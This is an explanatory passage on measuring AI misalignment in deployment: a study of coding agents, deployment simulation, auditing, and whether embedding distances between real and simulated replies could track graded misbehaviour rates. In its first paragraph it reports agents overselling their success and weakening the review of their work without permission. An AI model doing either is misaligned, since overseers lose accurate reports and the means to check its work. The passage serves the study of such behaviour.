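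Even with a good grader, a measured rate of misbehaviour applies only to the group of users it came from. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) counted misbehaviour in about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from the research organisation Transluce. The grader looked for agents that oversold their success or weakened the review of their work without permission. Severe cases of each appeared in nearly 2% of the public sessions. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% for overselling and zero for evading review, so a developer who tested only on sessions like these would have found almost no severe cases. Zhang also warns against using these data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

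Deployment simulation also misses very rare failures, even with a million simulated conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore lists it alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to provoke bad behaviour.

### Checking embeddings against the counts

Embeddings could help most with behaviour that nobody has named. A researcher could pool simulated and real replies, cluster their embeddings, and read the clusters that contain mostly real replies. The replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations would suit this especially well, because each opening has both a real and a simulated reply. Any difference beyond chance would have to come from the environment, because the prompts match. The researcher would need to include records of tool use.

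A single distance over all replies would be much less useful than direct counts, because the behaviours are rare. Together, the 20 behaviours appear in at most about 1.4% of GPT-5.4's replies. Replacing all of those replies with harmless ones would change the squared MMD by at most 0.0004.

Williams and colleagues didn't compute embedding distances, and no published study seems to have checked such distances against the gaps that they or Hsu and Arnesen measured. The closest evidence is about quality rather than safety. In Gao and colleagues' audit, MMD only loosely tracked accuracy, and the measures of prompt shift in LENS predicted losses no better across different kinds of shift.

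OpenAI may already have the data for a proper check. For each week of a model's deployment, researchers could compute the distance between real and simulated replies to the same openings, then see whether weeks with larger distances also had larger gaps in the graded rates. They would need many weeks, because four releases are too few to establish a correlation. They would also have to show that the distance predicts the gaps better than a simple measure such as the change in average reply length.
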